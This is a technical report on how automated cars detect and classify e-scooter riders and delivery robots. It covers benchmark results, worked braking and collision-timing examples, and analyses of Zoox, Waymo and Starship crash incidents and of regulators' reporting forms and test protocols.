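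The images also come from one city, mostly in daylight and good weather. The test may have been a little easier because the team used an earlier version of its own detector to help choose which images to label. Scenes in which that detector found nothing were therefore less likely to be included. People checked the selection by hand, but they would have had to watch all the video to find every rider the detector had missed.

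### From a car with a laser scanner

Automated cars commonly use laser scanners as well as cameras, and results for riders are much worse in tests of such systems. The best evidence comes from *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), which has since been updated with detectors from as late as 2026. The paper retrained detectors on 18 classes from the *nuScenes* recordings, including the personal mobility class that the official benchmark leaves out. The table gives average precision in percent. These numbers are not comparable with those from *MicroVision* because the test matches boxes in three dimensions.

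| Detector | Sensors | Personal mobility | Adult pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | laser scanner | 0.1 | 86.3 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 0.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepInteraction | both | 2.5 | 85.9 |
| CMT | both | 4.1 | 87.7 |
| CenterPoint combined with Co-DINO | both | 42.3 | 89.2 |

CenterPoint finds about 95% of the objects in the broad pedestrian group when their exact class doesn't matter. It has trouble identifying the exact class because a laser scan has few points on anything as thin as a scooter. In the errors examined, detectors most often confused rare kinds of pedestrian with adults.

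The method in the last row takes advantage of this. CenterPoint produces a 3D box, and Co-DINO, a camera detector, produces a 2D box in the image. The software projects the 3D box onto the image and checks whether the two overlap. If they do but their labels disagree, it keeps CenterPoint's position and Co-DINO's label. Camera images show more of what an object is, and Co-DINO could also learn from extra camera images without matching laser scans. With an older camera detector, YOLOv7, the same method scored only 18.9 on personal mobility.

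The improvement from 0.1 to 42.3 comes from very little data. *nuScenes* has only 395 personal mobility boxes, and the test used only part of the dataset, so a handful of people could account for much of the change. The class also isn't limited to e-scooter riders. Beyond 30 metres, every detector with a published result by distance scored 0.0 on personal mobility, including the combined detector, which scored 26.5 on bicycles at that range.

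More examples would probably help. CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the rarest classes in *Argoverse 2* and 3.5 on the rarest in *nuScenes*. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* suggests that this is because *Argoverse 2* has more examples of each rare class. The rarest classes differ between the two datasets, so the comparison is rough.

New laser datasets don't always label e-scooter riders. *Eyes All Around* (2026) describes 5,200 laser scans from traffic in Bengaluru, India, with labels for cars, trucks, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Stand-up scooters may have been rare on those roads, but researchers can't use the labels to measure how well a detector recognizes their riders.

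### From test images to cars on the road

None of these studies tested the software in a car that people can buy or in a robotaxi, so production systems may be better or worse than the published detectors. In-house work can be well ahead of the research literature. Apurv and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no existing model for detecting e-scooter riders. But Gilroy and colleagues report that in 2018, researchers at California Polytechnic State University worked with the city of Santa Monica on a system that detected and counted people riding scooters on sidewalks, using training data the researchers put together themselves.

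A company that wants to do the same first has to find enough riders in its recordings. *SearchAD*, co-written by researchers at Mercedes-Benz, describes how people went through 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets and labeled 90 rare classes, including "Cityscooter" and "Segway". This took over 7,000 hours of work across eight months. The paper also tests whether software could do the searching, by having models rank the images by how well they matched a written description. The best model without extra training reached a mean average precision of only about 15% for the group that contains scooters, Segways, skateboards and wheelchairs. A company that searched its archive this way would have to discard a lot of wrong images and would still miss many riders.

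Speed is another obstacle. The combination of CenterPoint and Co-DINO takes about 360 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, even with the two detectors running in parallel. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Its developers acknowledge that the combination would need further work to run in real time. In *MicroVision*, RF-DETR was the most accurate detector but also the largest, with more than twice as many parameters as YOLO11. Rasch and Pai consider it less suitable when a quick response is essential. They have released all three trained detectors with the *MicroVision dataset*, so other researchers could try them on video from a car.

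Production systems can also use a tracker to combine many images of the same rider, which these tests leave out. If errors were independent, a detector that recognizes a rider in 74% of images, as the 2021 pipeline did, would have about a one in 700,000 chance of failing in ten consecutive images, which is one second of video at ten images a second. The real chance is higher because a rider who is too far away or behind a van in one image usually still is in the next. None of these studies reports how far away the rider is when the system settles on the right class, which would be the useful measurement for a car that has to brake.

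## What happens on the road when the rider is seen but given the wrong class?

An automated car that labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian has still detected the rider, so it can measure the rider's speed and correct much of the mistake. The wrong label is most dangerous when the rider has just come out from behind something and the car has no time to do this. It also matters when the rider is standing still, because the car has no movement to measure yet.

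Nobody knows how often misclassifying a rider leads to a crash. Gilroy and colleagues argue that mistaking riders for pedestrians gives a car the wrong information for planning its path and avoiding accidents. But their experiments stop at classification and don't measure how a car would respond.

### From a label to a predicted path

Prediction software combines an object's position and velocity with assumptions about what that kind of road user can do, and the class label can determine those assumptions. For a pedestrian, the software may assume a speed of about 1.4 metres per second until the tracker has measured one. It may also assume that the person can stop within a step or turn on the spot, and that they will mostly stay on sidewalks and crossings.

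A rider at 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) can't stop or turn instantly. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration, so a rider braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop. If sideways acceleration is also limited to 3 metres per second squared, the tightest turn has a radius of v²/a, or about 10 metres.

Some developers write rules for how each class of road user moves. Others train a network on recorded paths, with the label as one of its inputs, so that it learns how each class usually moves. If the training data count riders as pedestrians, as Waymo's guideline does, the network will probably predict walking pace for a rider who has just come into view, because most pedestrians walk.

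Suppose a rider is 12 metres from the point where their path crosses a turning car's path. The car is 10 metres from the same point and moving at 15 km/h, so its front arrives after 2.4 seconds. Its rear, 4.5 metres further back, clears the point after 3.5 seconds. The table shows when the software would predict the rider's arrival if it relied only on a typical speed for each label.

| Label given to the rider | Assumed speed | Predicted arrival | Prediction |
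|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 20 km/h | 2.2 s | Collision or very near miss |
| Cyclist | 15 km/h | 2.9 s | Collision |
| Pedestrian | 1.4 m/s | 8.6 s | Car is gone 5 seconds earlier |
| Motorcyclist | 30 km/h | 1.4 s | Motorcycle is 8 metres past the point when the car arrives |
| Parked scooter | 0 | never | No conflict |

When the rider is labelled a pedestrian, the car appears to have plenty of time to turn first. But the rider actually reaches the crossing point a quarter of a second before the car, and is only 1.3 metres past it when the car arrives. Half the width of a car plus half the length of a scooter is about 1.5 metres, so the car would probably hit the back of the scooter.

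The cyclist label does little harm in this example, because the car would predict a collision and brake. The motorcyclist label is worse, even though it suggests a more dangerous road user, because the software would predict that the road will be clear by the time the car gets there.

The effect of a wrong label depends on the rest of the software as well as on the detector. A planner can allow for several possible speeds instead of relying on one prediction, or it can give way to anybody near a crossing. A car designed to be especially careful around pedestrians might give a rider mislabelled as a pedestrian more room than a correctly labelled one.

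### How quickly a tracker corrects the mistake

The table leaves out the speed that the tracker measures. Say the car takes ten images a second and each position is off by about 20 centimetres. The typical error in a speed calculated from two positions is then

√2 × 0.2 m / (time between the images)

The error in the estimated speed is nearly 3 metres per second for two consecutive images, which is too large to separate a walker from a rider reliably. For images half a second apart, the error is about 0.6 metres per second, and the rider is clearly too fast to be walking. Radar can be quicker still because it directly measures speed towards or away from the car.

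Half a second is soon enough in the example. If the car needs another half second to apply its brakes and then slows at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 3.8 metres, so it can wait almost a second and a half before it has to start applying them.

The car has less time if the rider comes out from behind a parked van. If the rider first appears 7 metres from the crossing point, still travelling at 20 km/h, and the car is 5.2 metres from that point, both would arrive after about 1.3 seconds. The car can wait only a third of a second before braking. If it spends half a second measuring the rider's speed, it can no longer stop before the crossing point, but a correct label in the first image would have let it brake in time.

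The detector is also most likely to mislabel the rider in this situation, because the van may still be hiding the scooter. A well-designed planner would slow the car down near parked vans anyway, since a child could run out from behind one.

Speed also doesn't distinguish a rider waiting at the kerb with one foot on a scooter from the pedestrian standing next to them. If both set off and the rider accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, after three seconds the rider will have travelled nearly 7 metres and the pedestrian about 4. The tracker will measure different speeds once they are moving, but a driver or a car may have to decide whether to turn before that. Rasch and Pai label a rider waiting at a light as an e-scooter rider partly for this reason.

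### How scooter riders differ from cyclists and walkers

A correct label is useful only if riders of that class behave alike, and differently from other road users. Rasch and Pai cite several studies showing that e-scooter riders, cyclists and pedestrians differ in speed, choice of route and braking distance, for example when they avoid an obstacle. These include field trials comparing bicycles with e-scooters (2022) and a field experiment on how riders of different micromobility vehicles control their speed (2023), both led by Marco Dozza. Pai and Dozza (2025) instead studied crash risk on rental e-scooters in everyday city use.

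A field trial can show how hard people brake when asked, which helps a developer set the limits of a motion model. A study of ordinary trips is better for learning where people ride and how often they brake. Rasch and Pai do not repeat the measurements, so their paper supports having separate classes but does not provide the numbers for a separate motion model.

They also write that e-scooters are often considered less predictable than bicycles, citing a 2024 comparison of the two in mixed traffic by Distefano and colleagues. If so, the e-scooter class should have a wider range of predicted paths than the bicycle class, and treating e-scooter riders as cyclists would make the predictions too confident.

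E-scooter speeds also vary widely. According to Gilroy and colleagues, riders can reach 45 km/h, fast enough to cover the 12 metres in the example in one second, compared with 2.2 seconds at 20 km/h. The software therefore needs to measure a rider's speed even when it has labelled the rider correctly. If it assumed 20 km/h for every scooter, it would badly underestimate how far fast riders travel.

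### The Zoox collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider collided with an unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10711* reproduces the crash report that Zoox sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The robotaxi was slowing to turn right, and the rider was travelling in the same direction in the kerb lane. The robotaxi braked to a stop as the rider began to enter the intersection, and the rider hit its right rear side and fell next to it.

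The robotaxi then started moving again with the rider on the ground beside it. It completed the turn without touching the rider and stopped a short distance down the street. The rider reported a chipped tooth and jaw pain, declined medical attention and rode away on the scooter. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the rider was the one turning, but the company's own crash report is the better source on this.

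Zoox paused its driverless operations and filed a safety recall two weeks later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect in the driving software that could make a Zoox vehicle lose track of a person lying at certain places right next to it and drive off. This could happen when the vehicle was stopped, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. At higher speeds, the software was very unlikely to lose track of the person, and if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert staff who could look more closely.

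Nothing in the recall report suggests that the software put the rider in the wrong class. The defect concerns any vulnerable road user lying next to the vehicle, so a pedestrian who had tripped could have been in the same danger. The robotaxi had also stopped before the collision. If it stopped for the rider, which the crash report does not state, it had detected the rider and predicted a conflict. But neither report gives the label the software assigned, so they don't completely rule out a classification error.

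A fall creates its own classification problem. One moving object, a person on a scooter, becomes a person on the ground and a scooter lying nearby. Rasch and Pai define a pedestrian as somebody walking or sitting who is not on a vehicle, which leaves a person lying in the road without an obvious class. A tracker that relies on an object keeping its class and shape might lose it when the rider falls. Zoox's description of the defect does not mention this mechanism, but the possibility is a good reason to include fallen riders in training data.

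The recall also shows how quickly a company can correct software in vehicles it owns. Zoox had installed new software in all its vehicles on public roads by 21 May, thirteen days after the collision. The recall covered 270 vehicles, and NHTSA considered it complete at once because Zoox had never sold any of them and so had no owners to notify.

A month later, a Zoox test vehicle was again slowing for a right turn in San Francisco when an e-scooter rider approached fast from behind in the bike lane. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10999*, the rider seemed to be trying to pass on the right, then suddenly veered to pass on the left. The report lists no injuries. Even a tracker that measured the rider's speed perfectly could have predicted the wrong path, because the speed did not indicate that the rider would change direction.

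Predicting a collision that isn't coming can also hurt people. Zoox (2025) describes two incidents from April 2024 in which motorcycles ran into the back of its test vehicles. In Las Vegas, the vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to it. In San Francisco, the vehicle braked because its software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic behind it. NHTSA analysed Zoox's records of hard braking and concluded that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox argued that the problem was too rare and too mild to count as a defect, but filed a safety recall in March 2025.

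Gilroy and colleagues fear a similar outcome from confusing riders with pedestrians, which they think could trigger needless emergency braking and rear-end collisions. But the two incidents Zoox describes involved a cyclist and motorcyclists, for whom developers have long had classes, and the company does not mention any mislabelling. So although these incidents are evidence that bad predictions injure people, they do not show whether wrong labels do.

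### "Other, see Narrative"

Crash statistics can't yet answer this question, partly because the crash report form for automated vehicles has no code for scooters. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields that companies must fill in, and the one for what the vehicle hit has codes for cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, poles and several other categories. An e-scooter rider would fit best under "Non-Motorist: Other", but Zoox used the more general code "Other, see Narrative" for the May collision.

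Another company could reasonably have chosen "Non-Motorist: Other" for the same crash. That code, like the fallback class in a driving dataset, mixes scooter riders with everything else that has no code of its own. Anyone counting collisions with e-scooter riders therefore has to read the written descriptions, parts of which are blacked out.

The codes for how people were moving have a similar gap. Two of them cover somebody "walking or cycling" along the side of the road or on the sidewalk. A person on a scooter is strictly doing neither, although a company would probably use these codes anyway.

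NHTSA's general databases of fatal and police-reported crashes, which cover all vehicles, have a more suitable term. One of their nine types of non-motorist is "Person on Motorized Personal Conveyance", which would fit an e-scooter rider well. Adding it to the form for automated vehicles would make crashes involving e-scooter riders much easier to find.

The crash report field that records what the vehicle hit would not show whether the software recognised the rider, because it reflects the company's judgement. A second field, for the class the software assigned just before the crash, would let researchers compare the two. A company could normally get this class from its own logs. Researchers could then check whether mislabelled riders are in crashes more often than correctly labelled ones, though they would also need to know how often the software mislabels riders when there is no crash.

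### Emergency-braking tests

Most cars on the road are private cars, and a test of automatic emergency braking with a dummy on a scooter would be more relevant evidence for them. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars sold in Europe, has no such test. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies targets that represent cars, motorcyclists, cyclists, and adult and child pedestrians. The table gives the speeds of the slower targets.

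| Target | Moving ahead of the car | Crossing as the car turns | Crossing in front of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult pedestrian | 5 km/h | 5 km/h | 5 km/h walking, 8 km/h running |
| Child pedestrian | – | – | 5 km/h, from behind an obstruction |
| Cyclist | 15 or 20 km/h | 15 km/h | 15 or 20 km/h; 10 km/h from behind an obstruction |

A scooter rider at 20 km/h would be as fast as the fastest cyclist in the tests and two and a half times as fast as the fastest pedestrian. A car that does well in the cyclist tests has therefore shown that it can brake for a bicycle-shaped target moving at about a scooter's speed. It might do worse with a scooter if it recognises cyclists by their wheels and frame.

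The turning tests resemble the worked example, with a car turning at 10 to 25 km/h across the path of a cyclist or pedestrian. To pass, the car has to avoid hitting the target altogether. But the cyclist target reaches its steady speed four seconds before the expected collision, which gives a tracker plenty of time to measure it if the sensors can see it, so a wrong label would matter relatively little. The test with a cyclist emerging from behind an obstruction is more demanding, but the cyclist's standard speed is 10 km/h, half that of the rider in the example.

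Euro NCAP includes stand-up scooters in its protocol's "robustness layers", which are variations that make a standard test more like real traffic, for example by adding rain, darkness or a different type of target. For the cyclist tests, it gives a "Powered Standing Scooter" as an example of a different target. Euro NCAP therefore treats an e-scooter rider as a variant of a cyclist, while Waymo's annotation guideline treats one as a pedestrian.

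A manufacturer can claim points for this variation without a track test if it submits evidence from real-world driving that the car can detect and classify such objects. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has a section for evidence on classification. Real driving includes many more riders, clothes and backgrounds than a test with one dummy. But the manufacturer collects the data itself, and the protocol provides no verification test for this variation.

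Few points depend on the type of target. Of the 20 points for pedestrians and cyclists, the cyclist tests offer one for all the variations together, split equally among those that apply. If there were eight variations, as in several of the car-to-car tests, a different type of target would be worth an eighth of a point, so a manufacturer could ignore scooters entirely and hardly affect its rating.

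Euro NCAP also discourages unnecessary braking. If a car can cut its speed by more than 35 km/h in an emergency, the manufacturer has to show that false alarms are rare in real driving. This matters for scooters because a car could avoid missing any by braking for every uncertain object, but it would then face the same risk of being hit from behind that Zoox's vehicles faced.

Another Euro NCAP protocol, the *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), defines a "Start from Stop" condition, in which the car moves off from a standstill. The Zoox robotaxi failed in this phase of driving. To detect the Zoox defect, the test would need a person lying right beside the car.

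The "E-scooter" target used by C-NCAP, China's rating programme, represents a small electric motorcycle with a seated rider, not a stand-up scooter. The manufacturer's data sheet, 4activeSystems' *4activeMC (C-NCAP E-Scooter)* (2024), lists its vehicle category as L3e-A1, a light motorcycle. A good result against this target is evidence that a car brakes for a rider whose shape and speed differ from those of someone on a stand-up scooter.

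## What does an automated car take a delivery robot or a driverless van to be?

Waymo said its software had classified a delivery robot as an inanimate object when one of its robotaxis drove into the robot in December 2024. That label is a poor basis for predicting what the robot will do next, because delivery robots move by themselves, though it is accurate in that the robot can't be hurt. A detector can label a driverless van "van", and the car can predict its path reasonably well, but the label leaves out that nobody is inside.

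### The collision in West Hollywood

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi with no passenger turned right at an intersection in West Hollywood and hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at 4 mph (6 km/h). TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. The robot crosses the street, reaches the kerb, backs up a little to correct its position and is starting towards the ramp when the car hits it. The two machines stayed locked together for a minute before separating.

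Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Waymo to NHTSA that is almost certainly about the same collision. The day is missing, but the month, the right turn and the speed match. The accounts differ on several points.

| Point | Video, as TechCrunch describes it | Waymo's spokesperson | Waymo's report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot paused | At the kerb, where it backed up | At the kerb | In the leftmost lane of the street the car was turning into |
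| Robot's signal | Unclear | – | Steady red hand |
| Car's braking | – | Hard braking before contact | – |

TechCrunch also wrote that neither machine was damaged, but Waymo's report lists damage to both. The accounts of the pause may describe two separate stops. Either way, the robot stopped and then moved again while the car was turning.

Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor had control of the robot, which was still the company's normal practice at intersections. TechCrunch does not say whether the supervisor was steering or only watching, so a person may have decided to start the robot moving again.

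TechCrunch asked Waymo whether the robotaxi had seen the robot. A spokesperson replied that the system had correctly observed an inanimate object, and that how it classifies road users affects how it behaves around them. It is more cautious around children and pedestrians, for example. TechCrunch linked this answer to a Reddit joke in which the car's computer finds no life form and rams the robot, and wrote that the sentiment was "not exactly wrong".

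That connection is the reporter's inference. Waymo didn't say that its car hit the robot because the robot was inanimate, or that the car would have avoided a pedestrian who moved the same way. The car also braked hard, so it wasn't treating the robot as something it could safely drive over. "Inanimate object" may not be the name of a class in Waymo's software, since a spokesperson could have used the phrase to summarise a more specific label. The most useful information would be the path the software predicted for the robot after it stopped, but neither TechCrunch's article nor the crash report includes it.

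The robotaxi nearly stopped in time. At 4 mph, a car slowing at 5 metres per second squared needs another 32 centimetres to stop. If the robotaxi was turning at 15 km/h before it braked, braking less than a tenth of a second earlier would have been enough. This estimate is rough because the real turning speed isn't public, but it suggests that a slightly more cautious prediction could have prevented the collision.

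### What "inanimate" leaves out

A planner has to estimate both how bad it would be to hit an object and where the object will be in two seconds. Classifying the object as inanimate helps with the first estimate, but the second depends on whether the object can move by itself. A delivery robot and a cardboard box are both inanimate, but only the robot might drive into the car's path.

Several common classes partly fit a delivery robot. *nuScenes*, for example, has a class for debris on the road and another for things that people push or pull, such as shopping carts.

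| Label | What a car would expect | What fits a delivery robot | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Uses sidewalks and crossings, moves at walking pace, can stop at once, is badly hurt if hit | Route, speed and stopping | No person to hurt; may roll straight backwards |
| Vehicle | Moves under its own power, keeps to a traffic lane, has people inside | Own power | Keeps mainly to sidewalks and crossings; nobody inside |
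| Cart | Moves when somebody pushes it, so a person is close by | Size and wheels | Moves with nobody near it |
| Debris | Stays where it is, or rolls or slides to a stop | Nobody inside | Starts again after stopping |

For predicting a delivery robot's movement, "pedestrian" is probably the best of the four labels. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) gives typical robot speeds of 5 to 10 km/h. At those speeds, a robot crosses a 3.5-metre traffic lane in 1.3 to 2.5 seconds, while a person walking at 5 km/h takes 2.5 seconds. A car that mistook the robot for a pedestrian would therefore predict a slow robot's movement roughly correctly but underestimate a fast one's speed. It would also overestimate the harm of hitting the robot. If it mistook an e-scooter rider for a pedestrian, it would judge the harm correctly but misjudge the speed.

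"Debris" is the most dangerous label for a stopped robot, because the car would then predict that it will stay put. Robots normally stop during a trip. Tong and Simoni cite a 2019 study by Jennings and Figliozzi in which sidewalk robots spent 30% of their transit time waiting for pedestrians. A tracker can help by recording that the object arrived under its own power. But if the robot was already standing behind a parked car when the automated car approached, the tracker has no record of it moving.

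Unlike a delivery robot, a shopping cart usually moves because someone pushes it. Platform Aeronaut describes two examples from Waymo's crash reports. In Culver City in February 2025, a pedestrian pushing a cart came up behind a stationary robotaxi and bumped into it. In Los Angeles six months later, a pedestrian standing in the road pushed a cart towards a robotaxi's lane, and the cart hit the side of the car. In both cases, a planner could have learned most from watching the person. Once released, a cart rolls on and slows down, so a simple physical model can predict its motion. The same model would fail for a robot, which can speed up, turn or reverse with nobody nearby.

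### When both sides wait

A robot also has to predict what cars will do. In April 2020, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, was waiting on the sidewalk while a city bus turned right in front of it. The driver told the Estonian news site Rus.Postimees, in the article *Невозможное возможно*, that about a third of the bus had passed the corner when the robot set off and ran into its right wheel. Nobody was hurt, and both machines were only scratched.

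The article also explains why drivers in Tallinn gain little by stopping for a robot. The robot has no right of way, and it waits until it has classified the car as a stationary object, which takes a long time. However, drivers must give way when turning into a road that a robot is already crossing.

Two people can settle who goes first with a wave or a nod, but a robotaxi and a delivery robot have to rely mostly on each other's movements. A stationary robot might be giving way, stuck at the kerb or waiting for instructions from a remote supervisor. If the car waits as well, neither moves. If the car treats the pause as giving way and goes, the robot may start at the same moment, which is roughly what happened in West Hollywood.

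A car can deal with this by turning slowly enough to stop if the robot sets off again. Waiting a moment longer usually delays the car by a few seconds. TechCrunch reports that Waymo and Serve had been in touch about avoiding similar problems, but gives no details of what they planned to change.

### The bus crash in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light. The driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply but hit the robot, and several standing passengers fell, according to *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* from ERR News, Estonia's public broadcaster. The robot, made by Starship Technologies, was delivering for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company.

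According to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026), video from the bus shows the robot crossing without stopping and passengers losing their balance, with some thrown from their seats.

The municipal bus company, TLT, said that up to nine people were injured, though the injuries may have been minor. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that none of the passengers indicated needing an ambulance and that the bus continued on its route. One passenger later complained of a health problem.

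A person was driving the bus, so the crash is no evidence of how automated cars classify robots. But the driver, like a detector, had to identify an object that suddenly appeared in front of the bus in the dark. Novikov said he did not know whether the driver could immediately tell if it was a robot, an animal or a cyclist.

Starship blamed the robot's reading of the traffic lights. Its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the lights may have interfered with the system's ability to read them, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. Aaviksoo also said that a light sensor had not worked properly, and that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching it. That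 last point is hard to reconcile with the bus, unless the robot failed to detect it or misjudged where it was going.

According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), Aaviksoo also pointed out that robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Starship's robots make 125,000 road crossings a day, so if they misread the signal once in every 4,000 crossings, they would do so about thirty times a day. Most of those mistakes would go unnoticed because no vehicle was coming.

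The dispute over whether the robot fled matters less for perception, but it shows another way these machines behave unlike debris. TLT said the robot drove off before the police arrived. Aaviksoo said the robot contacted Starship's support team, which moved it out of the road to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. A car stopped nearby would have detected the robot lying still after the crash and then starting to move, perhaps under remote control. Aaviksoo also said that nobody monitors the robots constantly, so other vehicles can't rely on a supervisor watching each crossing, as Serve's supervisor was in West Hollywood.

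If Waymo's report on the Los Angeles collision is accurate, both robots crossed against a red signal. An automated car would therefore take a risk by assuming that robots obey traffic lights, even if they do on nearly every crossing.

### How much caution an unoccupied machine deserves

If a 12-tonne bus hits a 35-kilogram Starship robot at 30 km/h and pushes it along, the bus loses less than 0.1 km/h, which passengers would hardly notice. So the braking almost certainly made the passengers fall. If the driver had been sure the object was a delivery robot, braking more gently would probably have been safer for everyone on the bus.

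But the driver could not be sure. A simple way to compare the risks is to brake hard when

p × H(person) + (1 − p) × H(robot) > H(brake)

where p is the probability that the object is a person, H(person) and H(robot) are the harms of hitting a person or a robot, and H(brake) is the expected harm from the braking itself. This assumes that hard braking would prevent the collision and that nothing milder would.

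Suppose the harm of hitting a person is 1,000, of hitting a robot 1, and of braking hard in a bus with standing passengers 20. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. The driver should brake hard if the chance that the object is a cyclist is above about one in fifty, so Novikov was probably right to defend the driver's decision. A classifier would have to be very reliable before its "robot" label could justify braking less.

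The West Hollywood robotaxi was empty, so braking hard carried almost no risk if nobody was following closely. In that situation, hard braking makes sense even for an object that is certainly a robot. Waymo's car did brake hard, so there is little to criticise in its emergency response. If the car made a mistake, it was earlier, when it started to turn across the path of a robot that could move again.

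An automated car should be almost as cautious around a delivery robot as around a person early on, when leaving the robot the same room loses only a little time. Once hard braking is the only option left, the car should be less willing to brake for the robot than for a person, because hard braking may injure its passengers or cause a crash behind it. Even braking for a good reason can lead to a crash. In Austin, Texas, in July 2026, a Zoox vehicle stopped for a pedestrian and a dog on a crossing, and the car behind ran into it, according to Platform Aeronaut.

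Avoiding a robot should still have some priority for an automated car. The bus pushed the robot along the road, and on a busier crossing the robot could have hit someone. Small objects can also seriously damage a car. In December 2025, a hand truck fell from a lorry in Brisbane, California, and a Waymo car drove over it. A vehicle had to be towed away afterwards, according to Platform Aeronaut. A motorcyclist who hit a 35-kilogram robot would be in much greater danger than someone in a car.

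The robot's owner loses property too. *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, lists Serve Robotics as the harmed party. That is a reasonable description when a robot is broken, and the harm is much smaller than in a collision with a person because the loss is a company's property.

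### Why later collisions may be missing from the records

Serve said that the West Hollywood crash was the first between one of its robots and a robotaxi. There seems to be no public report of a later collision between an automated car and a delivery robot, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. US companies originally had to report any physical contact involving an automated car. Since 16 June 2025, they have had to report only crashes that meet certain thresholds, according to IIHS, a safety research organisation funded by US car insurers. A slow bump that only scratches a robot might now go unreported.

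The crash report form has no code for delivery robots either. Waymo filed the West Hollywood crash under "Other, see Narrative", the same code Zoox used for its e-scooter collision. Platform Aeronaut records that Waymo used a different code, "Non-Motorist: Other", for a crash with a scooter rider in Phoenix in May 2025.

NHTSA's reporting order also treats delivery robots differently from carts pushed by people. Waymo filed the Culver City bump under the part of the order that covers vulnerable road users, because a pedestrian was pushing the cart. It filed the collision with the delivery robot in a monthly report under another part. This is sensible if the purpose is to count risks to people, but an automated car's failure to predict a moving robot then gets less attention than a harmless bump from behind while the car is stopped at a red light.

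### Robots and vans on the road

Tong and Simoni follow an earlier review in dividing delivery machines into sidewalk robots, road robots and larger autonomous delivery vehicles. The division is useful for a perception system because each kind moves like a different familiar road user. Sidewalk robots move like pedestrians, and delivery vans mostly move like other vans.

A small robot travelling in a bike lane at 20 km/h would move like a cyclist but be shaped like a box. A detector trained on sidewalk robots might recognise it but predict a quarter of its true speed. Labelling an e-scooter rider a pedestrian can cause the same error, but here the label would be correct. A "delivery robot" class that covered both sidewalk and road robots would need a wide range of speeds, or a second label for where the machine normally travels.

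Driverless vans are easier to predict, because they use ordinary lanes and have the shape and size of a small van. The absence of a driver also matters less to an automated car than to a human driver, since the car probably didn't rely much on eye contact. But when a driverless van stops, somebody may walk up to it from any direction to unload it, whereas a courier would step out of the driver's door. The van might also stand in the lane until a remote operator helps if its software can't handle an obstruction, so a car behind should not assume that it will soon move on.

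Knowing that a vehicle is empty isn't enough to decide how hard to brake for it. If a 2-tonne car hits a stationary 35-kilogram robot at 30 km/h and pushes it along, the car slows by about 0.5 km/h. If it hits a stationary, empty 1-tonne van the same way, it slows by 10 km/h almost at once, which could hurt the people in the car. Size matters more than occupancy here, and sensors can measure size without a class label.

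It is unclear whether other automated vehicles have trouble with these vans, because the largest reported fleets are in China and NHTSA's crash reports cover only the US. Neolix's claim of more than 25,000 vans gives a sense of how often they might meet other automated vehicles, but not of how well either vehicle handles the encounter.

### Cars without a front, and cars like oneself

Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi can drive in either direction and looks much the same from both ends. Detectors normally estimate which way a vehicle faces, and prediction software uses that estimate to forecast how a parked car will set off. An ordinary car parked at the kerb will usually set off forwards, but the same prediction for a two-way vehicle could be wrong by 180 degrees.

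The standard way of scoring detectors assumes that vehicles have a front. The *nuScenes* benchmark measures the error in a vehicle's direction over the full circle, so a detector that reports a car as facing backwards gets the largest possible error. For barriers, it ignores a difference of 180 degrees, because turning a barrier round changes nothing. The same is true of a stationary vehicle that can drive either way. Once the vehicle moves, a tracker can use its velocity to correct the direction. A planner that is about to pass a stationary one should allow for it to set off in either direction.

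Crash records also put Zoox's vehicle in an old category. Platform Aeronaut lists the robotaxi from the May 2025 collision in San Francisco as a "2024 Zoox sedan", although a sedan has a separate bonnet and boot. The entry for the Austin crash gives the model only as "Zoox". Anyone studying whether other drivers misjudge a two-way vehicle would have to recognise it under both descriptions and separate it from Zoox's converted test cars.

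Most robotaxis look more like ordinary cars. The Waymo car in West Hollywood was a Jaguar I-PACE with added sensors, so a detector should easily label it a car. But two robotaxis may run the same software. If both reach a junction together and each waits for the other, they have no difference in temperament to break the tie, as two human drivers might. A short random delay or direct communication between the cars would solve this. There is little sign so far of collisions between robotaxis. Waymo (2025), in notes on its published crash data, identifies one federal report involving two of its own cars, one of which was parked.

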